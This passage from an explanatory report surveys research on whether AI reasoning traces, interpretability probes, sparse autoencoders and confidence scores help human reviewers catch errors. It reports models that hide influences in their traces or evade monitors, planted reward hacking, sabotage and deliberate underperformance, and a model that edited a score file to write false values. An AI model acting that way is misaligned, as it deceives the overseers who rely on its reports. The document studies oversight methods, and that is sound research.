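The disclosure rate for the professor's opinion depends heavily on how disclosure is defined. Nearly every trace contained a word such as "professor", but the stricter judge found that only about half presented the opinion as a reason for the answer. A trace can mention the professor and then give an unrelated justification. DeepSeek-R1 had a disclosure rate of 74.8% in this study and 39% in Anthropic's test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure.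 These rates are therefore poor estimates of how often traces omit a cause in general, but they show that omission is common and varies with the model and the kind of influence.

The hints that models disclosed least are also the most likely to occur in office work. A caseworker's file may well include a colleague's opinion or the system's own earlier decision, but it would rarely include answers obtained without authorization.

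Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' answers to ordinary test questions, such as arguing for the same answer to two questions whose correct answers must be opposite. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

Defenders of traces object to how they are scored. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false, because any short text must leave out most of what happened in a large network. It also warns that developers might train models to mention hints without making their explanations any better. The objection is reasonable for minor influences but weaker in Young's cases, where the answer switched to the hinted option, because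 a reader would want to know about that influence before any other. The distinction between incomplete and false may not matter much to a caseworker, who cannot check a cause that the trace leaves out.

### What a reader can detect

A trace can omit a cause and still contain enough for a careful reader to notice that something is wrong. Researchers call this monitorability, or how accurately a reader (the monitor) can predict some property of what the model did. In most tests, the monitor is another language model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) instead measures whether a human reader could follow the trace and whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed for the output. A trace could pass both checks and still be unfaithful.

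Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a larger set of tests in December 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the three kinds of test in the set. In intervention tests, the researchers change the input, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer. In process tests, the model does a task with few possible routes to a solution, such as a problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor identifies which steps the model took. In outcome tests, the monitor predicts something measurable about the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The researchers show the monitor the trace alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything.

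The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears, which is the square of the two rates' geometric mean. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

In these tests, monitors generally did better with longer traces, and monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions. Monitors lost some of that advantage with GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its traces were less likely to contain incriminating information. OpenAI added that its findings about evasion came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

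That caveat does not explain the whole decline. The system card reports lower scores for Astra's traces at most lengths even when nobody had asked the model to hide anything. Most of the gap came from shorter traces, including more that were empty or nearly empty, and in several tests it largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length. The gap remained in a test with health questions, where a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers but the trace gave what looked like an independent justification. This resembles Young's finding about the professor's opinion. However, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. Monitors given only actions and outputs did better with Astra overall, but monitors given the traces as well generally did worse.

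Short traces are not always less useful. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) studied models trained to reason more briefly and found that monitorability was mostly preserved. Faithfulness mostly fell, mainly because the models' final outputs became less consistent, though some methods cut traces by 40% to 65% without any loss of faithfulness. A short trace's usefulness probably depends more on what it leaves out than on its length.

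A monitor that reads a model's reasoning trace may succeed without relying on it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested a monitor that correctly distinguished answers that a hint had changed from those it had not, but a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well. A fair test of the caseworker's written reason would likewise compare judgments made with it to judgments made from the output and the file alone.

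Sometimes a trace is also fully visible but the reader cannot judge it. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three OpenAI models some program code, another model's analysis of its security flaws, and the correct answer. The panel had to label each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. It chose the right label for 42% of the analyses by the main model under test, whereas labelling them all "correct" would have been right for 53%. Across three tested models, the panel recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one case, every panel member accepted a claim that hidden characters would make a program write past the end of its memory, although the functions involved all stop at the same character. Two human experts given the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was difficult but not impossible.

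### When a task needs written reasoning

The main objection to the hint experiments is that their hints were too easy. A model can read "the answer is A" and act on it in a single pass through the network, without writing anything about the hint. If the model has to work something out in writing, the work should appear in the trace.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). In the earlier design, a model could pick the hinted option by chance, so METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that the models could not solve and whose whole-number answers were hard to guess. It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some stated the answer, while others required the model to solve a second puzzle first. METR classed a clue as requiring written reasoning if a model almost never got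 the clue's answer without it.

In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three traces in which the model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps for working it out. METR's standard was looser than Young's, because a trace passed if it showed every major step, even if it never mentioned a clue. Under a stricter rule that required a mention, the models did not reliably pass, even on difficult clues.

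METR also built a detector that was given the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not. It did almost as well on clues simple enough to use without reasoning, probably because a model that had not solved a hard problem could seldom produce a convincing solution. If only 10 of 1,000 runs used a clue, however, the detector would flag nearly all ten along with about 38 runs that did not, so only about one alarm in five would be right. METR had written an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention clues unusually often.

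Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a limit to this reply. They gave models patient records with 22 details and asked for one of ten thyroid diagnoses. To measure the influence of one detail, they removed its sentence and compared how often the model reached the right diagnosis over large numbers of runs. If $p_1$ is the rate with the detail and $p_0$ the rate without it, the detail must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

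$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

With rates of 80% and 60%, for example, $R$ is 25%. If only 5% of the traces for correct answers used the detail in their reasoning, the traces would score 0.05/0.25, or 0.2 out of a possible 1. The researchers kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning, so the trace could not be justifying an answer the model already had.

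In the cases where the patient's sex measurably affected the model Qwen3-8B, it influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses. An entry called "query on thyroxine", a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The model's reasoning traces almost never included either as a reason, though they often began with a list of all the patient's details. A language model labelled the traces, and the researchers agreed with about 95% of the labels they checked by hand.

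Bürger and colleagues explain the difference from METR's result by arguing that a model may need written reasoning to reach a diagnosis without needing it to take the patient's sex into account. To check whether sex affected the answer only at the last moment, they inserted it after the model had finished the reasoning needed for its answer. This reproduced about 7% of the full effect, so most of the influence had come through the reasoning itself, apparently as a slight bias in many steps. They guess that an influence becomes reliably visible only if the model has to spend a stretch of reasoning specifically on it.

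This result comes from harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, and the method measures a share of many traces without showing which individual diagnosis was affected. Even so, it concerns the kind of influence that a benefits office has most reason to fear. A mistake in adding up four bank accounts would probably show in the written reasoning, because the sum takes several steps, but a slight tendency to doubt applicants with foreign surnames requires no written steps and could go unseen.

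The reply may also cover fewer tasks as models improve, because work that once had to appear in the trace may no longer appear there. OpenAI found that Astra could do far more than earlier models with reasoning blocked, and cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

### A summary as evidence

Nearly all these tests used full or nearly full traces, but the caseworker sees at most a summary. Li and colleagues distinguish four levels of access: the model's internal activity, the raw trace, a processed version of the trace, and the explanation on the user's screen. They argue that information can be lost at each step. A summary may omit the hesitation, backtracking and self-correction that would have warned a reader. It may also be more coherent than the original trace, or add claims that the trace does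 not support. Li and colleagues have not measured these effects and leave them to later work.

The nearest comparison comes from Young's data, which cover both the trace and the answer the user reads. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of answers did. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its traces and in none of its answers. The prompt asked for a single option, so many answers may have been too short to mention anything else. A summary written to describe the trace could do much better. But an office that shows only the final answer and its justification would leave out many of the disclosures in the trace.

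If a summary mentions a colleague's note, the caseworker can check it. A summary that omits the note is less informative than a full trace that omits it, because the summariser may have removed the mention. If the model disclosed such notes 70% of the time and the summariser kept 80% of those disclosures, the caseworker would see the note mentioned in 56% of cases. Published monitorability scores don't include the loss from summarising. Outside evaluators face the same obstacle when a developer withholds traces. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, so it could not compare how often Sol and Astra showed awareness of being tested. It compared Astra with GPT-5.5 instead.

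An office can measure the combined loss in the reasons shown on its own screen without seeing the raw trace. It could take several hundred old applications that the system reliably grants, add a colleague's note recommending refusal, and run them again. It could also run the unaltered files several times to see how many outputs change by chance. If 40 grants turn into refusals and 28 of the written reasons mention the note, the disclosure rate is 70%, with a plausible range of about 55% to 82%. The office could repeat the test with a changed surname or an earlier refusal in the file, because a high rate for one kind of influence is weak evidence of a high rate for another.

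## Readings from inside the model tested on models with known properties

An interpretability endpoint reads a model's internal activity rather than its written reasoning. Researchers check these readings on models in which they have planted a behaviour, or on text they have already labelled.

### From internal activity to one score

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces an activation for every token, a list of often thousands of numbers that the next layer takes as input. An endpoint copies the activations at one chosen layer, often near the middle of the model. This takes little extra computation, because the model produces the activations anyway.

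A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If $x_j$ is the activation of token $j$, $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a fixed offset and the text has $n$ tokens, the score is

$$s = \sigma\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\Bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To find the weights, a developer runs texts that people have labelled through the model and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the scores separate the two groups.

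In this invented example, activations have only three numbers and the benefits office wants to detect text about a disability. Training produced the weights (2, −1, 1) and an offset of −1.

| Token | Activation | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| "My" | (0.1, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.0 |
| "wheelchair" | (2.0, 0.2, 0.7) | 4.5 |
| "broke" | (0.8, 0.4, 0.3) | 1.5 |

The average of the three sums is 2. Adding the offset gives 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the probe flags the text. Reading the 0.73 as a probability is not justified until the developer has checked its calibration.

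If the same three words appear in a letter with 27 other tokens whose sums are all zero, the average falls to 0.2 and the score to 0.31, so the probe misses them. Using the highest token instead of the average would give a score of 0.97 however long the letter is. But one stray word, such as the name of a firm that sells wheelchairs, is then enough to trigger the probe.

### From internal activity to labelled features

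A sparse autoencoder does not need a list of properties to look for. It learns a large collection of directions from a great deal of internal activity, then rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

$$x \approx \sum_k a_k d_k$$

Here $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$ and $a_k$ is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features. An endpoint returns the strengths, along with a label for each active feature.

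Researchers label the features afterwards, usually with another language model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the standard procedure in a 2025 research update. The labelling model is given passages that activate a feature to different degrees, and some that don't activate it, and proposes a description. To score the description, researchers have a model use it to estimate how strongly the feature activates on new passages, then correlate the estimates with the true strengths. Smith and colleagues warn that a plain average of these scores over all features can be misleading, because the few features that are active most often may be the ones without a clear meaning.

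A label is therefore a hypothesis about a feature. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini labelled one feature of Llama 3.1 8B "references to software documentation and APIs". *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes features that predicted a property well for reasons their labels did not explain. The feature behind the entry "foreign surname: weak" on the caseworker's screen might respond to unusual spelling, or to names of any kind. The office could test this by changing the surname in some letters and the spelling of street names in others, then checking which change affects the feature's activation.

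### Who can get a reading

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can capture its activations. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes free tools and programming interfaces that work without a graphics processor. One of its newer services returns a written description of an activation instead of a list of features. By default, each user can make 120 of these requests an hour, with up to 16 tokens per request. This limits a user to 1,920 tokens an hour, or about two 1,000-token letters, so the service is better suited to research than to handling a caseload.

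Goodfire sells access to its Silico platform on request. It claims that its tools monitor models in production and that it deploys these tools with customers. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire also promises to show when a prediction comes from real understanding of a subject. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, so a buyer should ask for test results on cases with known answers.

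Google and Anthropic themselves read the internal activity of Gemini and Claude. Anthropic has released code for its latest method, but the public demonstration runs on open-weight models. An office that uses a closed model could run the same letter through an open-weight model and read that model's activity instead, but the reading would not describe the model that made the decision.

### Searching a model for a planted behaviour

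In 2025 Marks and co-authors trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective searched for it with auditing tools, and three found it. That is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to show which tools mattered, and no team can repeat the search once it knows the answer. In a later exercise by Taylor and co-authors, auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

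In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with a language model so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering every user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents describing it. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

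The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model being tested, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. It did 16 runs per model with each tool. In the table, "many prompts" means that a helper model wrote a varied set of inputs for the investigator.

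| Extra tool | Access it needs | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, many prompts | Control of the exact input | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, many prompts | Control of the exact input | 53.2% |
| Model continues a reply with a fixed opening, many prompts | Control of the exact input | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Chat | 30.9% |
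| Pushing internal activity towards honesty | Internal activity | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not read the model's internal activity. Five others did, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. On the hardest models, which combined training on example conversations with the stronger training against confession, no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

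The result for sparse autoencoders is directly relevant to the benefits office, because the test used Goodfire's autoencoders on Llama 3.3 70B, the combination that Neuronpedia offers. The autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model, with one clear exception. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. In one such model, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder helped because features about regulation and criticism of government prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy. But with two of the prompting tools, the investigator found the same behaviour in 15 runs.

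Counting a success when one guess in ten is right favours every tool, because the nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. A compliance officer would have to follow up all ten. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training of this kind leaves readable traces, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out.

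### When good evidence does not help the investigator

Some tools supplied accurate evidence but did not improve the investigator's search, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the answers needed to pass the tests. The autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was close to the truth. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

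In other runs, the investigator could make the model continue raw text but had to write its own prompts. It never tried this in two thirds of those runs, and overall it did no better than with chat. The helper model improved its results by writing the prompts for it.

Misleading evidence did more damage than unused evidence. When researchers pushed a model's activity towards honesty, it often admitted to faults it did not have, and the investigator pursued them. Investigators with Petri's transcripts questioned the model roughly a third as often as those without, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the transcripts. The investigator recognised a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with the transcripts. This resembles automation bias, though the investigator was a language model.

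People may not make the same mistakes as a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as investigators become more capable. Still, the benefits office would give its caseworkers less processed material than this investigator received, because the researchers had to filter the autoencoder's output in several stages before it was short and clean enough to use.

### Probes on unfamiliar text

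Smith and colleagues compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders at detecting whether a user's request to the open model Gemma 2 9B was harmful, a task with labelled answers. They trained on 4,046 requests, some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They tested on 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. They expected the autoencoder to do better on these requests, since a rule that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on quirks of the training data.

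The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. No single feature of the autoencoder could separate even the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features could, but it lost more accuracy than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the gap arose because the autoencoder's features do not add up exactly to the original activation, and the remainder contained useful information. After this and similar results elsewhere, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

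The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. It separated the two sets because only the harmless one contained questions. They corrected the data before training the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcut. Kantamneni and colleagues could find such flaws with simpler methods too.

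A high score on one task does not reliably predict the score on another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether a model's internal activity shows that a question has no answer in the given text. On familiar data, linear probes were about 90% accurate and the best autoencoder features about 80%. On other datasets, both gave uneven results, and a few features still worked where the linear probes failed.

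Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with the harmful request placed among large amounts of ordinary code.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
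|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe using the highest single tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Probe using the highest ten-token stretch | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first two rows show the same effects as the wheelchair example on a large scale. Averaging dilutes a short harmful request with the harmless text around it, and using the highest-scoring token raises false alarms because a long prompt has many tokens that could trigger one. The ten-token stretch is a compromise between the two. Training on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the training cost.

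As with METR's clue detector, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. With ten attacks among 100,000 harmless long prompts, even the compromise would raise about 1,200 false alarms.

The averaging probe also missed 70.5% of short attacks that used known jailbreaks, which seems to conflict with the AUROC of 0.999. However, AUROC measures only ranking, whereas Kramár and colleagues fixed a threshold in advance, chosen mainly to avoid false alarms on ordinary traffic. They also included harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Smith and colleagues had found it best to use the highest value in a prompt instead of the average. Any of these differences could have contributed to the discrepancy.

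The probe with the ten-token stretch missed only 2.4% of attacks with known jailbreaks. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the probe missed 42.5% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues combined the two, so that the probe decides when its score is very low or very high and the language model judges the cases in between. About 8% of prompts went to the language model, and the cost was about a fiftieth of using it every time. The combination had a lower error than either alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini. A benefits office could send the uncertain cases to a caseworker instead, but the test does not show how well a person would judge them.

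### The accuracy signal and the stated confidence

Probes can also supply a confidence score. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked whether models that state poorly calibrated confidence contain a better estimate internally. They ran each question 50 times on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to find the share of correct answers. They trained one linear probe to predict this share from the activation at the end of the question, before the model began to answer, and another to predict the confidence the model would state.

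In Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracy probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the confidence probe explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The researchers compared the two probes' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so in that model the activity that predicted a correct answer was almost unrelated to the activity that predicted high stated confidence.

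The similarity between a related pair of directions also depended on the prompt. It reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the model also solved the problem in the same reply. This is a reason to ask for the rating in a separate request, which is easy to try even without access to the model's internal activity.

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe, which estimates the model's chance of answering a question correctly, to correct the model's confidence rating. In a separate run, they added a multiple of the confidence direction to the model's activity while it wrote its rating, a technique called steering. They chose the multiple that on average produces the number the probe estimated. This reduced ECE on mathematics problems in all three models.

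| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The improvement is large, but the main comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of showing the reviewer the probe's estimate directly, which would require neither steering nor averaging 50 ratings per question. The probe reads the activation before the answer exists, so it estimates how hard the question is for the model, not whether a particular answer is wrong. If two runs on the same letter produced "grant" and "refuse", both would get the same score. The method also needs questions with checkable answers for training, and nobody yet knows whether the two signals stay separate in much larger models.

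### Words the model has not written

A probe detects only what its developer trained it to detect. The benefits office could train one probe for disability and another for surnames, but neither would detect it if the model had begun to mark down letters in poor English. Some newer methods return words that nobody chose in advance. One is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and co-authors at Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

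For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in activity affects the words the model produces at that point or later, and average the effect over a thousand prompts. They apply this average to a new activation to get a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write at some point, even if those words never appear in the current reply.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports readings from a model that colleagues had trained to sabotage code. At the start of its replies to ordinary programming requests, the readings included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while those from an unmodified model contained nothing similar. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. "Manipulation" appeared in the readings as it typed the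 false values. These examples show that the method can reveal a planted purpose, but not how often it would miss one or raise a false suspicion.

A word on the list also does not prove that the output depended on it. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) cite a clinical test with a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazards in a model's internal activity and the model acting on them in its output. They argue that no deployment should be authorised on internal evidence alone. Anthropic's researchers checked for dependence by changing the internal activity. When they asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, its activity contained "spider" and it answered 8. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6.

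Similar changes had no effect on some tasks. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed Claude's answer about the language of a passage, but Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. According to Anthropic, the patterns the lens reads account for less than a tenth of internal activity, and much routine processing bypasses them. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token. So the surname may have affected the decision even if "surname" is missing from the list, particularly if the effect is slight and habitual.

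### Which model produced the reading

The caseworker's screen shows the features next to the refusal as if both came from the same run, but the vendor may compute the features on a separate copy of the model, possibly an older or compressed version. The customer receives only labels and numbers, which look the same in either case. A vendor's signature would not prove which copy produced the features, just as a signed log entry does not prove which model ran.

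An office that runs an open-weight model itself can capture the activations in the same run that produces the decision. It should log the versions of the model and the autoencoder, the layer, and the wording of each label, because relabelling a feature later would change what the screen appears to have shown. If a vendor runs the open-weight model, the office can put a sample of letters through its own copy and compare the readings. Small differences between machines are normal, but a feature that is strong in one copy and absent in the other needs an explanation. The office cannot rerun a closed model, so it has to trust the vendor or an auditor the vendor lets in.

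## Experiments with human reviewers

The tests described so far do not involve the caseworker. Researchers compare the decisions people make with and without an accurate score or a faithful explanation to see whether it helps them catch errors.

### Counting the errors people catch

In the usual experiment, participants answer questions whose answers the researchers already know. Some answer alone, some see an AI's answer, and others also see a confidence score or an explanation. The researchers choose the questions so that the AI is wrong on a fixed share, often 40% or 50%, because a nearly perfect AI would make too few errors to study. They then separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

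Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight difficult trivia questions with two possible answers each. A fictional assistant called Theta answered half correctly. Its responses came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

| Shown with Theta's answer | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong | Average |
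|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised average accuracy by about three points, but participants caught fewer of Theta's errors because they agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. This loss is harder to see in an average when the AI is more accurate. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, the explanation would have raised accuracy from 62.7% to 72.1%, and people would still have caught fewer errors.

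An aid can also help people do better than they would alone, but no better than the AI would alone. In 2024 Vaccaro and co-authors combined 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A fair comparison therefore includes the AI's accuracy without human help.

Many experiments also record what people would have decided without the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In 20 of them, participants first decided alone, then saw the advice and could change their decision. The informative cases are those where the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right.

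| First decision | AI's advice | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person accepted good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person rejected good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person resisted bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The advice misled the person |

Two measures summarise these rows. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the first two, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the last two:

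$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{good advice accepted}}{\text{person wrong at first, AI right}}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\text{bad advice resisted}}{\text{person right at first, AI wrong}}$$

If a caseworker was wrong at first on 40 files where the system was right, and switched to the system's answer on 30 of them, his RAIR is 0.75. If he was right at first on ten files where the system was wrong, and kept his decision on four, his RSR is 0.40. He followed most of the system's good advice, but also most of its bad advice.

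Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake. These may be the worst cases for an office, since nothing prompts the caseworker to look again. Asking participants how much they trust the AI doesn't identify these cases either. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning in which researchers had planted errors, and higher trust and agreement were associated with catching fewer of them. Readers were also poor at noticing a missing step.

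### Learning what a score means

Many models give confidence scores that are too high, but a reviewer might learn to discount them. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people recruited online. Participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw the AI's answer for which colour had more dots and a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the score could help. The AI was right half the time, and each participant made 50 judgments with one of four kinds of score.

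| Kind of score | Accuracy in the first ten judgments | Accuracy in the last ten |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high scores meant errors | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for scores that were too high or too low. With overconfident scores, they accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end. The reversed scale was much harder to correct for. In that group, 44% of participants were still no more than 60% accurate over the last 20 judgments, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

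Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how a person turns the AI's score $c$ into a private estimate $v$ of the chance that it is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI, and $w$ is how strongly they respond to the score. At the start, average values were about 0.60 and 0.69, so a typical participant treated a score of 50% as a 65% chance that the AI was right. After each answer, the person compares the estimate with the result and shifts $b$ and $w$ in proportion to the error. If the AI is wrong after reporting 90%, both go down. For a participant to learn the reversed scale, $w$ had to become negative. It reached −2.15 on average among those who learned, and 0.01 among those who did not. The second group had stopped using the score rather than continuing to read it the wrong way round.

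This is encouraging for scores with a steady bias, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The scores separated right from wrong answers so well that a perfect user could have been correct 97% of the time, which corresponds to an AUROC above 0.99. In Kim and Kang's tests, stated confidence had an average AUROC of about 0.70. Practice would not let a caseworker recover information that the score lacks. He would also rarely get immediate feedback, because a wrong refusal may come to light only on appeal and a wrong grant may never be discovered.

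In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and co-authors, which used more ordinary confidence scores, people trusted the AI more when its score was higher. Their decisions did not become more accurate, because they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.

### Scores in a clinic and a lie-detection task

Doctors can weigh a confidence score against their own knowledge. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians worked first alone and then with the AI's suggestion. Later rounds added the AI's probabilities, the suspected tumour location, and areas marked with high or low confidence. Each round had ten images, and the AI's overall accuracy was 81%.

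Showing clinicians a score below 90% made them trust and agree with the AI less and take longer than showing no score. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when scores were 90% or more, which the researchers attribute to overreliance. The increase in trust with high scores was small enough to be chance, though the researchers call it substantial.

The accuracy result is weak evidence too. Everybody completed the rounds in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected later ones. High and low scores also appeared on different images, which may have differed in difficulty. The published table reports an 8.7-point fall for low scores as statistically insignificant, which is hard to reconcile with a significant 1.5-point fall among the same clinicians. One of the figures may be a misprint.

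A high confidence score can make people follow an AI's verdict less closely. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read accounts of events such as operations and car accidents, each with an AI verdict on whether it was true. Participants followed a model presented as 89% accurate more than one presented as 54% accurate. But they departed further from verdicts given with more confidence, especially verdicts that the writer was lying. Their changes either made the AI's judgments worse or did not improve them.

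Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people overestimating their ability to spot lies, and discuss the social consequences of calling someone a liar as another reason. A caseworker may react differently to a confidence score of 0.92 beside "refuse" than beside "grant", although refusing an application is not the same as accusing the applicant. An experiment with only one kind of verdict would not detect any such difference.

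### Explanations for puzzles and for written arguments

The effect of an explanation can change completely with the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles each, in which they had to choose the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer, then saw either a heatmap or a written explanation. They could revise their answer at each step, and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

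| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

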